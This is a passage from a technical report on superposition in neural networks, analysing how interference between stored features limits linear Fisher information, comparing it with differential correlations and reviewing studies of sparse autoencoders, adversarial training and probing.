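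Restrictions on the feature values can prevent collisions even when this condition fails. For two active features, the condition requires sets of four independent directions, which the plane of the three arrows cannot contain. The decoder above still recovers every pair because the values are never negative.

If h contains any noise, a decoder can also confuse combinations of feature values that produce nearly the same activation vector. A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, requires the distance between two activation vectors to stay close to the distance between the combinations that produced them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that random directions satisfy this condition with high probability if m is at least a constant times k ln(d/k). When the condition holds and h contains no noise, the decoder that minimises the sum of absolute values exactly recovers every combination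 of up to k active features.

Garg and colleagues calculate the width needed when one fixed linear readout per feature must do the job. Every readout must be within ε of the true value for every combination of up to k active features with values between −1 and 1. They prove that a width proportional to k² ln d is enough, and that a width proportional to

(k²/ln k) × ln(d/k)

is necessary, with constants that depend on ε. The k² arises because unfavourable combinations exist in which the overlaps all have the same sign. If each overlap is below ε/k, even k of them cannot add up to more than ε, and random directions achieve overlaps this small at a width proportional to (k/ε)² ln d. For the necessary width, Garg and colleagues show that in a much narrower layer some readout must have at least k overlaps of the same sign above ε/k, however cleverly one chooses the readout vectors.

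They also prove a version for features that are either 0 or 1, where a readout only has to be above a threshold when its feature is active and below it otherwise. The required width grows in the same way. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout doesn't help, because neither changes the order of the readouts. This is consistent with the ReLU's success in the two-feature code, where the score was average squared error and the combination that defeats the ReLU is rare.

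Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap with a million features, 100 of them active. They give about 920 dimensions for sparse recovery and about 20,000 for linear readout, and observe that a typical language model's 4,096 dimensions lie between the two. Both figures come from setting the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, so they compare rates of growth and do not predict the width of a real layer. The lower bound on linear readout applies only if ε is greater than √5 × k^1.5/√d, which is 2.2 for these numbers and so exceeds the largest possible feature value. The theorem for features that are 0 or 1 covers this case as stated, but its constant is also unknown.

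The width in Vompa's guarantee for a given combination grows only in proportion to k, so the extra width protects against unfavourable combinations. These may or may not matter for the inputs a network receives.

A layer can be wide enough for sparse recovery but too narrow for linear readout. In that case h still contains the information, but a linear decoder cannot extract all of it, whereas in a collision the information is no longer in h.

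All of these decoders need the feature directions. Compressed sensing assumes they are known, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls unrealistic for neural networks, because an observer has to estimate them from the activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how much this matters on artificial data with known features. A decoder that used the true directions and solved each input separately recovered the features almost perfectly at every size they tried, even in combinations absent from the training data. Sparse autoencoders failed on the new combinations, mainly because they had learned the wrong directions. The first decoder also did worse with those directions than with the true ones.

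An observer's failure to find the directions does not reduce the information in h, so the decoder with the true directions is the right comparison for judging how much information h contains. It is less clear whether the network itself uses this information, because its next layer usually applies a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can carry out iterative sparse decoding, but the proof does not show that trained language models do so.

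### Interference between features that occur together

The decoders above are designed to eliminate interference. Prieto and colleagues argue that this is often the wrong aim, because real features are correlated, while most work on superposition assumes they are independent.

The simplest case is again two features in one dimension. Suppose the features each have variance 0.01 and their correlation is ρ, and the network stores them in the same direction, so that h = (a₁ + a₂)/√2. Reading either feature along that direction gives the average of the two values, so the readout for feature 1 is half of feature 1's value plus interference equal to half of feature 2's. If the features always have equal values, the readout is exactly right, and without the interference it would be half the correct value. In general, the readout explains a share (1 + ρ)/2 of each feature's variance, which is 50%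 for uncorrelated features and 95% at a correlation of 0.9.

The linear Fisher information about feature 1 rises from 100 to 1,900 between these two cases. In the second case, a₂ increases on average when a₁ does, so μ′ is longer than it would be from feature 1's direction alone. The scatter of a₂ around that average is also smaller, so there is less noise.

Prieto and colleagues extend this to many features. Consider an autoencoder like that of Elhage and colleagues, but without the ReLU. The best such network keeps the m directions in which the list of feature values varies most, called its principal components, and discards the rest. If the values vary in only m independent ways, nothing is lost, and every readout equals its feature. With values measured from their means,

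|wᵢ|²aᵢ + interference = aᵢ

and therefore

interference = (1 − |wᵢ|²)aᵢ

The interference is proportional to the signal and supplies whatever the feature's own direction does not. The proportionality is only approximate for real data, because they also vary slightly in the discarded directions, which causes reconstruction error.

### The bag-of-words experiments

To test this on realistic correlations between known features, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common ones such as prepositions. Each feature records whether one word appears in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.6 million blocks for training and 180,000 for validation. They trained autoencoders with a ReLU to compress the 10,000 features into far fewer dimensions and reconstruct them.

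Such a network can store each word at nearly full strength and use the ReLU to suppress interference, or it can place related words close together so that the interference between them helps the readout. The first method needs a feature direction of length about 1 for each of the 10,000 words, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. In the linear solution, the sum is only m, the number of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, the average squared length is 0.1, so a typical word supplies only a tenth of its own readout and other words supply the rest.

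Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of a network's weights, therefore favours the linear solution. The reduction in weight size is largest when the bottleneck is tight (m is much smaller than the number of features). The experimental results were consistent with this reasoning. With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the team added weight decay.

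A smaller experiment, with 12 artificial features correlated in a cycle, showed the change from one method to the other as the number of dimensions increased. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle that matched their correlations. With six to ten dimensions, it stored them in opposite pairs, as in the code h = a₁ − a₂, and relied on the ReLU. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction.

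The months of the year form a similar cycle in real text. January shares a block with February or December more often than with August. The network's learned directions for the months also lay roughly on a circle when plotted in the two dimensions in which they differed most. None of these directions was perpendicular to the others, yet a separately trained linear decoder explained 98% of the months' variance.

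Seasonal words lay near the months they occur with, so "December" raised the readout for "Christmas". When all 12 months appeared in a block, as in a list of dates, their contributions nearly cancelled, and the network did not falsely detect "Christmas". When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its readout was about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the validation blocks that contained "Christmas", the readout was closer to 1 with interference than without it.

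Reconstructing words about the Beatles depended even more on interference. These words were too rare to get much representational space, and the network hardly reconstructed them when they appeared alone, but in normal text it explained more than half of their variance. The ReLU was still necessary because other words about music could raise the readout for "Beatles" in a block that never mentioned the band. Together with a negative bias, it suppressed most of these false readings.

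Even with constructive interference, many words still required nonlinear decoding. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues classified the 522 most frequent words as recoverable by a linear decoder and another 4,073 as recoverable only by a nonlinear one. A network can also arrange words sensibly without representing each one accurately. Words for which this network explained less than 30% of the variance still fell into meaningful clusters, because it had placed them with the words they usually accompany.

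The setting is deliberately simple, and the team acknowledges that it lacks much of what language models represent. However, similar clusters and a circle of months also appeared in a small transformer trained to list the words it had seen so far. The team has no complete theory of when a network will rely more on constructive interference than on filtering.

### Dependence on the training correlations

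Prieto and colleagues note that the network learns its arrangement from the correlations in its training data, so interference matches the signal less well on test data with different correlations. This limits how far constructive interference answers the noise view. Their validation blocks came from the same collection as the training blocks, so the reported benefits depend on the correlations staying the same.

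In the two-feature example, a network that learns h = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 from data with a correlation of 0.9 between the features explains 95% of each feature's variance. On new data with the same variances but no correlation, it explains 50%, and at a correlation of −0.5 only 25%. Retraining the linear readout would not help, because the average of the two features remains the best linear estimate of each from h.

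Vompa uses the phrase "Christmas in July" to make the same point about language. Understanding an unusual combination may require recovering each feature without help from the features that usually appear with it. In the bag-of-words network, "Christmas" has a weak readout in an unfamiliar context, and the bias that prevents false readings in December contexts weakens it further.

Storing correlated features in the same direction also creates a collision. In the code h = (a₁ + a₂)/√2, feature 1 alone produces the same activation as feature 2 alone. In the code h = a₁ − a₂, which stores the features in opposite directions, both features together produce the same activation as neither. The shared direction works well when the features nearly always occur together, and opposite directions work well when they rarely do. In each case, the collision involves combinations that are rare in the training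 data, but it causes frequent errors if those combinations are common where the network is used.

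## Whether interference has the form of differential correlations

In the simplest case, interference does not have the form of differential correlations. Differential correlations add noise along μ′, the direction in which activity moves when the variable changes. When feature directions are evenly spread, the other features add nearly the same noise in every direction, and slightly less along the direction of the feature being read. No published work appears to compare interference with differential correlations by name, so this section derives the result from the definitions already given. Published results on feature directions and on radio networks are close to this result and agree with it.

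### The information about one superposed feature

Take feature i as the variable and treat all the other features as noise. If the others vary independently of feature i, raising aᵢ by one adds wᵢ to the average activation vector, so μ′ = wᵢ. Suppose also that the features are uncorrelated, that each has variance σ², and that each direction has length 1. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. When every feature varies, the covariance of h is σ²WWᵀ. Holding feature i fixed removes its own contribution:

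Σ = σ²(WWᵀ − wᵢwᵢᵀ)

Evenly spread directions form a tight frame, for which WWᵀ is d/m times the identity matrix. The noise variance is then σ²d/m in every direction perpendicular to wᵢ, and σ²(d/m − 1) along wᵢ. The signal lies entirely along wᵢ, so

I = 1/[σ²(d/m − 1)] = m/[σ²(d − m)]

For the three arrows with σ² = 1, this gives 2. For two features stored in opposite directions in one dimension, it gives 1/σ², or about 101 when each is active 1% of the time. Both match the earlier values.

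Suppose a 1,000-dimensional space holds 5,000 features, and each feature is active with value 1 on a random 1% of inputs, so that σ² = 0.0099. The information about any one feature is 1,000/(0.0099 × 4,000), or about 25.3. The best linear readout therefore has a typical error of 0.2, a fifth of the difference between an active and an inactive feature.

The same algebra arises in radio networks where many phones transmit at once on the same frequencies. Each phone multiplies its signal by its own code, a list of numbers, and the base station receives the sum of all the coded signals. Recovering one phone's signal with a linear receiver is the same problem as reading one feature from h. In *Joint Receiver and Transmitter Optimization for Energy-Efficient CDMA Communications*, Buzzi and Poor (2007) consider the case in which the phones outnumber the entries in each code. They find that, with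 equal received power and the best codes, which form a tight frame, the load (the number of phones divided by the code length) must stay below 1 + 1/γ, where γ is the ratio of signal power to interference plus noise. In the notation for features, this means γ must be below m/(d − m).

For features, γ corresponds to σ²I, which is 0.25 in the example. More transmitting power cannot overcome the limit, because every phone's signal is also interference for the others. Similarly, multiplying all the feature values by ten would not make any of them easier to read relative to its own range.

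A more general formula covers uneven directions. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use a quantity called leverage, written here as ℓᵢ:

ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ

Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the features add up to m. Among linear readouts that recover feature i at full strength, the smallest possible sum of squared overlaps with the other features is 1/ℓᵢ − 1. Multiplying this by σ² gives the variance of the best readout's error, so

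I = ℓᵢ/[σ²(1 − ℓᵢ)]

If the directions are evenly spread, every feature has leverage m/d. In the example, this is 0.2, and the formula again gives 25.3. Shi and colleagues list a related quantity, feature capacity, which is |wᵢ|⁴ divided by the sum of squared inner products between wᵢ and every feature direction, including itself. Replacing leverage with capacity in the formula gives the information available to a decoder that reads along wᵢ. Leverage is never smaller than capacity, because the best linear readout cannot do worse than this decoder.

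### Sampling units from one network

One can subsample a network on paper too, taking N of its m units. On average, the sampled units contain a share N/m of each direction's squared length. The noise variance along the sampled part of wᵢ is σ²(d/m − N/m), which gives

I_N ≈ N/[σ²(d − N)]

The table compares this with two other kinds of noise. In the third column, the units have the same variances but no noise correlations. The last column adds differential correlations with ε = 0.05 to that uncorrelated noise.

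| Units sampled | Interference | Uncorrelated noise | Uncorrelated noise plus differential correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 25.3 | 20.2 | 10.1 |

Under interference, the curve of information against number of units bends upward. The first 100 units add about 2.1 to the information, and the last 100 add about 3.1. With differential correlations, the curve flattens.

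The upward bend comes from the noise correlations between units. For any two units, the covariance is −σ² times the product of their slopes. This is the pattern of differential correlations with the sign reversed, as if ε were −σ². Putting that value into the formula for the cap gives

I_N = I₀/(1 − σ²I₀), where I₀ = N/(σ²d)

The minus sign arises because fixing feature i removes that feature's own variation, which lay along wᵢ. The noise is equal in every direction when all the features vary, so removing this variation leaves slightly less noise along wᵢ than in other directions.

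Noise and signal correlations therefore have opposite signs in every pair of units, so by the sign rule the noise correlations help the decoder. They are typically only about 0.0002 in size, but together they raise the information in 1,000 units from 20.2 to 25.3. Shuffling the inputs separately for each unit would remove this benefit, but in a population whose information is near a cap, it would greatly increase the information.

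A formula from Moosavi and colleagues for the gain from one more unit shows how the two curves diverge. If all the noise covariances equal ε times the product of the slopes, the gain is

(new unit's slope)² × (1 − εI_N)²/ω

Here ω is the part of the new unit's noise variance that cannot be predicted from the other units. When ε is positive, the middle factor shrinks as information accumulates. Once a population has reached 90% of its cap, the factor is 0.01, so another neuron adds only about 1% of what it would add alone. In the interference example, ε is −0.0099 and the factor grows from 1 to about 1.56. The last unit sampled adds over 50% more than the first, because the decoder can use the units already sampled to remove some of that unit's interference.

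The difference would also show on the plot that Kafashan and colleagues used to estimate a cap in mice, with 1/I_N against 1/N. Interference gives a straight line there too:

1/I_N = σ²d/N − σ²

The line's intercept at 1/N = 0 is −σ², whereas a cap would make it positive. The line has no physical meaning beyond N = 1,000, because this network has only 1,000 units.

### Three ways to add units

The effect of increasing the number of units depends on whether one samples more of an existing network, builds a wider network for the same features, or lets the number of features grow with the width.

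If the number of features stays at 5,000, the same formula applies to a whole network of width m and to N sampled units. When directions are evenly spread in a 4,000-unit network, they are also evenly spread in a sample of 1,000 of its units, so the information is 25.3, the same as for a whole network of 1,000 units. As the width approaches 5,000, the information grows without limit, because at 5,000 all the directions can be perpendicular.

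If the load stays at 5, d is always 5m and the width cancels:

I = m/[σ²(5m − m)] = 1/(4σ²)

This is 25.3 at every width. The table assumes that σ² stays at 0.0099.

| Width | Whole network, 5,000 features | Whole network, load of 5 | 1,000 units sampled from the network with a load of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| 2,000 | 67.3 | 25.3 | 11.2 |
| 4,000 | 404 | 25.3 | 5.3 |
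| 5,000 | No limit | 25.3 | 4.2 |

The constant value in the third column is an upper limit on the information at any width, but not a limit for subsamples of a single network, because each row is a different network. The last column shows that the 1,000-unit network is not equivalent to any 1,000 units of a wider network, because those units have to carry traces of many more features.

The ceiling arises because each feature's direction has length 1 no matter how many units it covers. Covering more units therefore leaves less signal in each, while each unit's noise variance stays at about 0.05. In a recorded neural population, by contrast, each new neuron adds its own slope, so the squared length of μ′ grows with N.

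If the artificial networks were rescaled to keep a unit's average squared slope at 1, each unit's noise variance would have to grow in proportion to the network's width, and the total variance would grow as the square of the width. Moosavi and colleagues point out that this cannot happen under subsampling, where a neuron's variance does not depend on how many others the experimenter includes, so the total variance grows only in proportion to N. The rescaled networks therefore could not all be subsamples of a single population, and the 2026 proof that only differential correlations cap information does not apply to them.

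The radio literature reports the same ceiling for random codes. Buzzi and Poor describe an earlier result for networks in which the number of phones and the code length grow without bound in a fixed ratio. The ratio of signal to interference plus noise then converges to a constant that depends on the load, the background noise and the received powers, but not on the particular codes. With equal powers and no background noise, their equation gives 1/(load − 1), the same value as for evenly spread directions.

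As with the noise variance calculated earlier, the ceiling holds only if wider networks have proportionally more features active on each input. If only 50 of the 25,000 features in the 5,000-unit network were active at once, σ² would fall to about 0.002 and the information would be about 125.

### When a differential term is more than algebra

As with the input neurons discussed earlier, any covariance with finite information I can be written as the sum of a valid covariance and a differential term εμ′μ′ᵀ, for any ε up to 1/I. If ε were larger, the remaining covariance would give the best decoder's estimate a negative variance.

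In the example, 1/I is 0.0396. The noise described above as equal in all directions minus a small differential term can also be written as a different noise plus a differential term of up to 0.0396. Both descriptions give the same matrix, so the matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either.

A code that Borobia and colleagues construct for another purpose shows why this matters. They stack several copies of the same set of perpendicular directions. Five copies of 1,000 directions give 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, and each feature shares its direction with four others. WWᵀ is still five times the identity matrix, so Σ is the same as for evenly spread directions that are all different, and the information is again 25.3. If the directions are not aligned with single units, the average curve for sampled units is also the same.

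In this code, though, the four other features that share feature i's direction move h exactly as feature i does. They contribute 4σ²wᵢwᵢᵀ, which is a differential correlation with ε = 0.0396. The remaining features lie in perpendicular directions and do not affect the readout.

The two codes can behave differently in a wider network. If the same 5,000 features spread out over the added dimensions, the largest possible ε falls to about 0.015 at a width of 2,000 and 0.0025 at 4,000, and reaches zero at 5,000. If each group of five features keeps sharing one direction, ε stays at 0.0396. Sampling units from a 5,000-unit network with shared directions would show a true cap, with information rising to 25.3 over the first 1,000 units and staying there over the other 4,000.

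Describing interference as differential correlations explains a cap on information only if the same positive ε persists as a single population grows. At a fixed load, ε = 0.0396 can be obtained at every width, but each width is a separate network. Within any one network, information is still growing at an increasing rate when the last unit is included.

The directions must also coincide exactly. If another feature's direction lies at a small angle to wᵢ, part of the signal lies outside that direction, and a decoder can use that part if the width is large enough and there is little other noise. As in the neural case, near alignment produces a cap only if the angle shrinks fast enough as the population grows.

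### Inherited uncertainty

A closer analogue of differential correlations is the error that comes from blurred or ambiguous input, such as a sentence whose writer may or may not be angry. The network stores its estimate of the feature, including this error, along wᵢ, so an overestimate moves h exactly as a higher true value would.

This is inherited uncertainty. If the error has variance ε and is independent of the other features, it adds εwᵢwᵢᵀ to the noise covariance. Its variance adds to that of the interference:

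1/I = σ²(d − m)/m + ε

Suppose the inherited error has variance ε = 0.05, which is a typical error of 0.22 in a feature that is 0 when inactive and 1 when active. In the network with 1,000 units and 5,000 features, the total error variance then rises from 0.0396 to 0.0896, and the information falls from 25.3 to about 11.2, roughly what 500 of the 1,000 units carried without the inherited error.

| Width, with 5,000 features | Interference alone | With inherited uncertainty, ε = 0.05 |
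|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25.3 | 11.2 |
| 2,000 | 67.3 | 15.4 |
| 4,000 | 404 | 19.1 |
| 5,000 | No limit | 20 |

Widening the network removes the interference but leaves the inherited error, so the information cannot exceed 1/0.05 = 20. If the error is Gaussian, this limit also applies to every decoder of h, even one with complete information about the other features.

The calculation gives an inherited error only to feature i. If every feature had an independent inherited error of the same size, the other features' variances would rise to 0.0599, their interference would increase, and the information in the 1,000-unit network would be about 3.5. The ceiling would still be 20, because a wider network can separate feature i from the other features' errors but not from its own.

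Interference also distorts estimates of the ceiling made from sampled units. With both effects present, the line on the plot of 1/I_N against 1/N has an intercept of ε − σ² at 1/N = 0. In the example the intercept is 0.0401, which gives an estimated ceiling of about 24.9 instead of 20. If ε is smaller than σ², the intercept is negative even though inherited uncertainty sets a real ceiling.

Zylberberg and colleagues note that real neurons cannot have purely differential noise, because each neuron's variance would then depend on the square of its slope, whereas the variance of a spike count tends to follow its mean. Nearly pure differential correlations are realistic, however. A deterministic network adds no variability of its own, so once it is wide enough to remove the interference, inherited uncertainty can be the only noise in a feature.

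Interference in one layer can become inherited uncertainty in the next. Suppose the second layer has 10,000 units but receives only linear readouts of the 1,000-unit first layer. The best readout of feature i has an error variance of 0.0396, and the second layer stores this error along with the feature's value. By the argument about limited input, no linear decoder of the second layer can recover more than 25.3 units of information, even if all the feature directions there are perpendicular. The extra units would have removed the interference if they had been in the first layer. A nonlinear step between the layers could avoid the loss by suppressing the interference before the second layer stores the value.

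Whether inherited uncertainty limits the whole network depends on where else the network has evidence about the same property. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* makes a similar distinction in its model of the brain, between noise that limits the information in one area and noise that limits the information in all areas together. If some of the noise in one area comes from another, a decoder that reads both may be able to remove it.

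Suppose two parts of a network each contain an estimate of the same property, with an error variance of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the average of the two estimates has a variance of 0.025, and the information ceiling, which is the reciprocal of the variance, rises from 20 to 40. If 0.03 of the variance comes from error common to both estimates and the other 0.02 is independent, the average has a variance of 0.04 and the ceiling is 25. If the errors are identical, the second estimate adds nothing. The common part of the error still limits the information however many such estimates the decoder combines.

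### The effect of correlated features

The results so far assume uncorrelated features. If features 2 and 3 in the three-arrow example have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the information about feature 1 is

I = 2/[σ²(1 + ρ)]

With σ² = 1, this is the formula given at the start of the report for two neurons with equal slopes. Arrows 2 and 3 add up to −w₁, so any fluctuation that features 2 and 3 share moves h exactly along the line of w₁. At ρ = 1, all the interference is differential, and the information falls from 2 to 1. At ρ = −1, the interference is perpendicular to w₁, and the decoder can avoid it.

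More generally, a shared fluctuation in many features is differential if their directions, weighted by how much each feature fluctuates, add up to a multiple of wᵢ. In the earlier cluster of ten neighbours, each neighbour had a private axis, so even a fluctuation common to all ten would have a component outside wᵢ that a decoder could use. Correlated features would cap information only if their combined direction stayed aligned with wᵢ as the network grew.

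Features correlated with feature i also change μ′, which can increase the information, as in the constructive interference that Prieto and colleagues describe.

Training influences which of these cases occurs. Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks stored correlated features in perpendicular directions when there was room, and close together when there was less. When there was too little room even for that, the networks kept only the features' principal component, a single combination of them. The networks tended to give anticorrelated features opposing directions.

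When a network stores two features only as their sum, they share a direction in the same way as the copied directions above. For the earlier pair, with a variance of 0.01 each and a correlation of 0.9, the information about either feature is limited to 1,900. This limit is high because the features are correlated, but widening the network does not raise it until the network stores them separately.

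Correlations between features also change how load should be measured, because linear readouts can be exact if the feature values vary in no more than m independent ways and h preserves them all. Whether there is a ceiling at fixed load therefore depends on how quickly the number of independent ways the features vary grows with width, which can't be determined from the number of features alone. For inherited uncertainty, correlated features can raise the ceiling if they provide separate evidence about the same property, but not if they share the same error.

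### The effect of uneven directions

Uneven directions give some features more information and others less. If half of the 5,000 features have a leverage of 0.1 and the other half 0.3, the average leverage is still 0.2, but the information is about 11.2 for each feature in the first half and 43.3 for each in the second. Compared with a uniform leverage of 0.2, average information rises from 25.3 to 27.3, but average error variance also rises, from 0.0396 to 0.0561. Whether the uneven arrangement is better depends on which average is more important and which features matter most.

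Borobia and colleagues measured unevenness in 40 sets of directions from released models, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from weight matrices inside one language model. With the best linear readout for each set, the average squared interference was between 0.6% and 20% above the minimum possible for that number of features and dimensions. Random directions exceeded the minimum by at most 0.05%. A 20% increase in the example would raise the average error variance from 0.0396 to about 0.0475, so the formula for evenly spread directions approximates averages reasonably well, though individual features can differ much more.

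The unevenness reflects something the models learned. In one comparison, sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a language model gave values 0.4% to 0.7% above the minimum. The trained model's values were further above the minimum in all ten layers. These measurements use estimated directions, which may differ from the features the network uses. They also give every direction the same length, so they leave out differences in how strongly each feature varies.

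With a fixed number of features, unevenness changes how quickly information grows but does not necessarily prevent it from diverging. The leverages add up to m and none can exceed 1, so they must all equal 1 when m reaches d, provided that no direction is a weighted sum of the others. While m is below d, some features may benefit much less from added width than others. In the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, weakly represented features could have large overlaps that did not shrink with width.

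In an uneven network at a fixed load, the ceiling on information differs between features. If a feature's leverage stays the same as the networks grow, the information about it does too, but its leverage may also change from one network to the next. The curve for sampled units can also have steps, for example if a feature lies mainly on a few units and a sample includes one of them. Inherited uncertainty still limits the information about each feature to 1/ε, whatever its leverage.

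### The effect of nonlinear decoders

All the information values for interference describe linear decoders. Borobia and colleagues prove that the average squared interference in a linear readout depends on the feature values only through their variances, means and correlations. Having 99% of the values exactly zero affects the figure of 25.3 only by making σ² small, but a nonlinear decoder can use the zeros directly.

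On average, 50 of the 5,000 features are active. The previous section's rule for sparse recovery, k ln(d/k), gives about 230 dimensions if its unknown constant is 1. The network has 1,000, so if the constant is not too large, a sparse decoder that knows the directions can recover all the values exactly on typical inputs, leaving no error from interference.

This also affects the ceiling at fixed load. At a load of 5 with 1% of the features active, the required width is about 0.23m times the constant. This grows in proportion to the actual width m, so a sparse decoder continues to succeed as the networks grow if the constant is below about 4. In that case, h contains the information about every feature, and the ceiling of 25.3 applies only to linear decoders. If the features are active more often, the required width can exceed the actual width, and some of the error becomes unavoidable.

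By contrast, features that share exactly the same direction create collisions, which no decoder can resolve, as Borobia and colleagues observe. Truly differential interference therefore remains even with better decoding, at least for features with the same range of values.

Nonlinear decoding cannot remove inherited uncertainty either. A population of N neurons has roughly N² quadratic statistics, such as products of two neurons' activities, and roughly N³ cubic ones. Earlier theoretical work concluded that the information in quadratic statistics could grow in proportion to N. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* objects that this work ignored the limited input to the cortex, which makes these statistics largely redundant. The same holds for a wide layer of an artificial network. A nonlinear decoder can exploit an unusual error distribution, as it could when the experimenter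 turned the bar by one of only two angles, but it cannot recover information that never reached the layer.

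## What trained networks show and what experiment would decide

The curves in the previous section depend on how a network arranges its features, and only measurements of trained networks can show that arrangement. Researchers have estimated how many features a layer holds, trained networks in ways that change interference, and tested how many units a classifier needs to detect a feature. None of the studies discussed here estimated μ′ and Σ for a labelled feature, so none directly tested for a cap.

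### Estimating the load

The load is hard to measure because researchers don't have a list of a real network's features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate it with a sparse autoencoder. They add up how strongly each learned feature is active over many inputs and divide by the total for all features. This gives each feature a share pᵢ of the activity. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

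F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F is 10 when ten features have equal shares of the activity, but only about 1.6 when one feature has 91% and the other nine have 1% each. The team measures superposition as F divided by the number of units.

In 100 small networks that compressed 20 known features into five units, estimates from sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights. In one early layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 learned features were active at least sometimes. The paper's text gives an effective number of 5,600 for this layer, but a figure caption gives 10,000, or 20 times the number of units. Either figure implies a load of at least 10.

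Bereska and colleagues also compressed networks that reverse or sort short sequences. The reversing networks had about 12 effective features and the sorting networks about 10. When the networks had fewer units than features, they failed at the task instead of superposing the features, probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input, so interference would be constant.

The team interprets F as the number of units needed to avoid interference. This is doubtful because, in the example with one strong feature and nine weak ones, all ten still need perpendicular directions to avoid interference. The measure also can't detect features that share the same direction. In the earlier code with 5,000 features on 1,000 shared directions, a sparse autoencoder could find only the 1,000 directions. F would be about 1,000, which implies no superposition, even though this is the arrangement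 in which interference caps information.

The count also depends on the autoencoder. With a weak sparsity penalty, it kept rising as the autoencoder got larger. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare networks, not as an absolute count.

### Changing interference through training

Adversarial training trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it. If superposition makes networks easier to attack, as it seemed to in the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, adversarial training should reduce superposition. In *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) reported that it did.

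In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained small autoencoders with 100 features and 20 dimensions. In the clearest experiment, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. Normally trained networks dropped none when each feature was active on 10% or 12% of inputs. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing features that attacks can easily disrupt.

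The attack could change the input by a tenth of the input's average length, which works out to about 0.9 or more in this experiment. A weak feature's value never exceeded 0.2, so it is unsurprising that the networks dropped these features. Elimadi also reports that dropped features interfered more than retained ones, but the formula for this compares the 20 units with one another, not the 100 features.

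In image classifiers, Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the effective number of features by up to 100% when a network had to distinguish two classes of image, but reduced it by up to 60% when it had to distinguish ten. Networks with one hidden layer lost features if the layer had eight units but gained them if it had 512, even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper network, early layers lost up to half of their effective features while late layers gained up to four times as many. The team suggests that networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, and that networks without it have to remove some. Elimadi's autoencoders, with five features per dimension, fit the second case.

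These results are weak evidence about a cap on information. An attacker looks for the worst combination of changes, whereas linear Fisher information describes average variability. Elimadi's attacks also change the feature values, which has two effects that the experiments don't separate. A change in feature i's own value moves h along wᵢ, as inherited uncertainty does, and changes in other features add interference.

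Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, tried to suppress interference in small image classifiers by adding SoLU, a function that strengthens the largest activations relative to the others. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in MobileNet-type networks but by only about 1% in ConvNeXt. The team concludes that the MobileNet designs depend on interference.

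But SoLU weakens any small activation, whether it comes from interference or from a useful feature. The loss of accuracy also depended on how the networks rescaled their activations, and it fell to 17% in the MobileNet design with a different rescaling method. The experiment therefore shows that some networks rely on their weaker activations, but not that those activations are interference.

### Detecting a feature from more units

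Probing studies come closer to producing the curves needed to test for a cap. A probe is a classifier trained to detect a labelled property from a network's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used linear probes limited to a small number of units. They tested over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

One of their examples shows how a decoder can overcome interference by using more units. Three units in the same layer were active for the phrase "social security", but each was also active for many unrelated phrases. Their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other word combinations the team observed.

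Gurnee and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two problems. In alternating interference, only one of two features is active, and a decoder must identify which. In simultaneous interference, both are active, and the decoder must detect both instead of reading one at twice its strength. If two independent features are each active with a small probability p, alternating interference occurs in proportion to p and simultaneous interference in proportion to p². Two different phrases can't end at the same word, so simultaneous interference never occurs between them. A ReLU decoder would then make no errors on the code h = a₁ − a₂.

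For these phrases, the probes' error fell steadily as the team allowed more units, then stopped falling. There are simpler explanations for this plateau than a cap. The task was easy, because each probe only had to distinguish a phrase from pairs that shared one of its words. The method also selected the most useful units first, so later units were bound to add less. Random samples of units would avoid this bias. Probes for false statements, by contrast, kept improving up to about 1,024 units, where accuracy in the best layer reached 90%.

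Once accuracy is high, it is also a poor measure of information. Suppose a feature is present in half the inputs and the noise is Gaussian. Increasing the information from 25 to 100 then raises accuracy from 99.4% to more than 99.999%, a change that would look flat on a graph.

Larger models represented programming languages and facts about people with fewer units, but the number of units for parts of speech and compound words changed little. A property can also split into narrower ones as models grow. A small model may have one unit for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate units for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. A probe for the broad property may then need more units in the larger model, even if that model carries more information about it.

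### What sparse autoencoders miss

Sparse autoencoders never rebuild activations completely. Shi and colleagues describe measurements by Engels and colleagues (2025) on one layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B. The unexplained share of the variance fitted the formula

0.186 + 2.708/D^0.317

where D is the number of directions in the autoencoder. The formula gives about 31% for 16,000 directions and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%.

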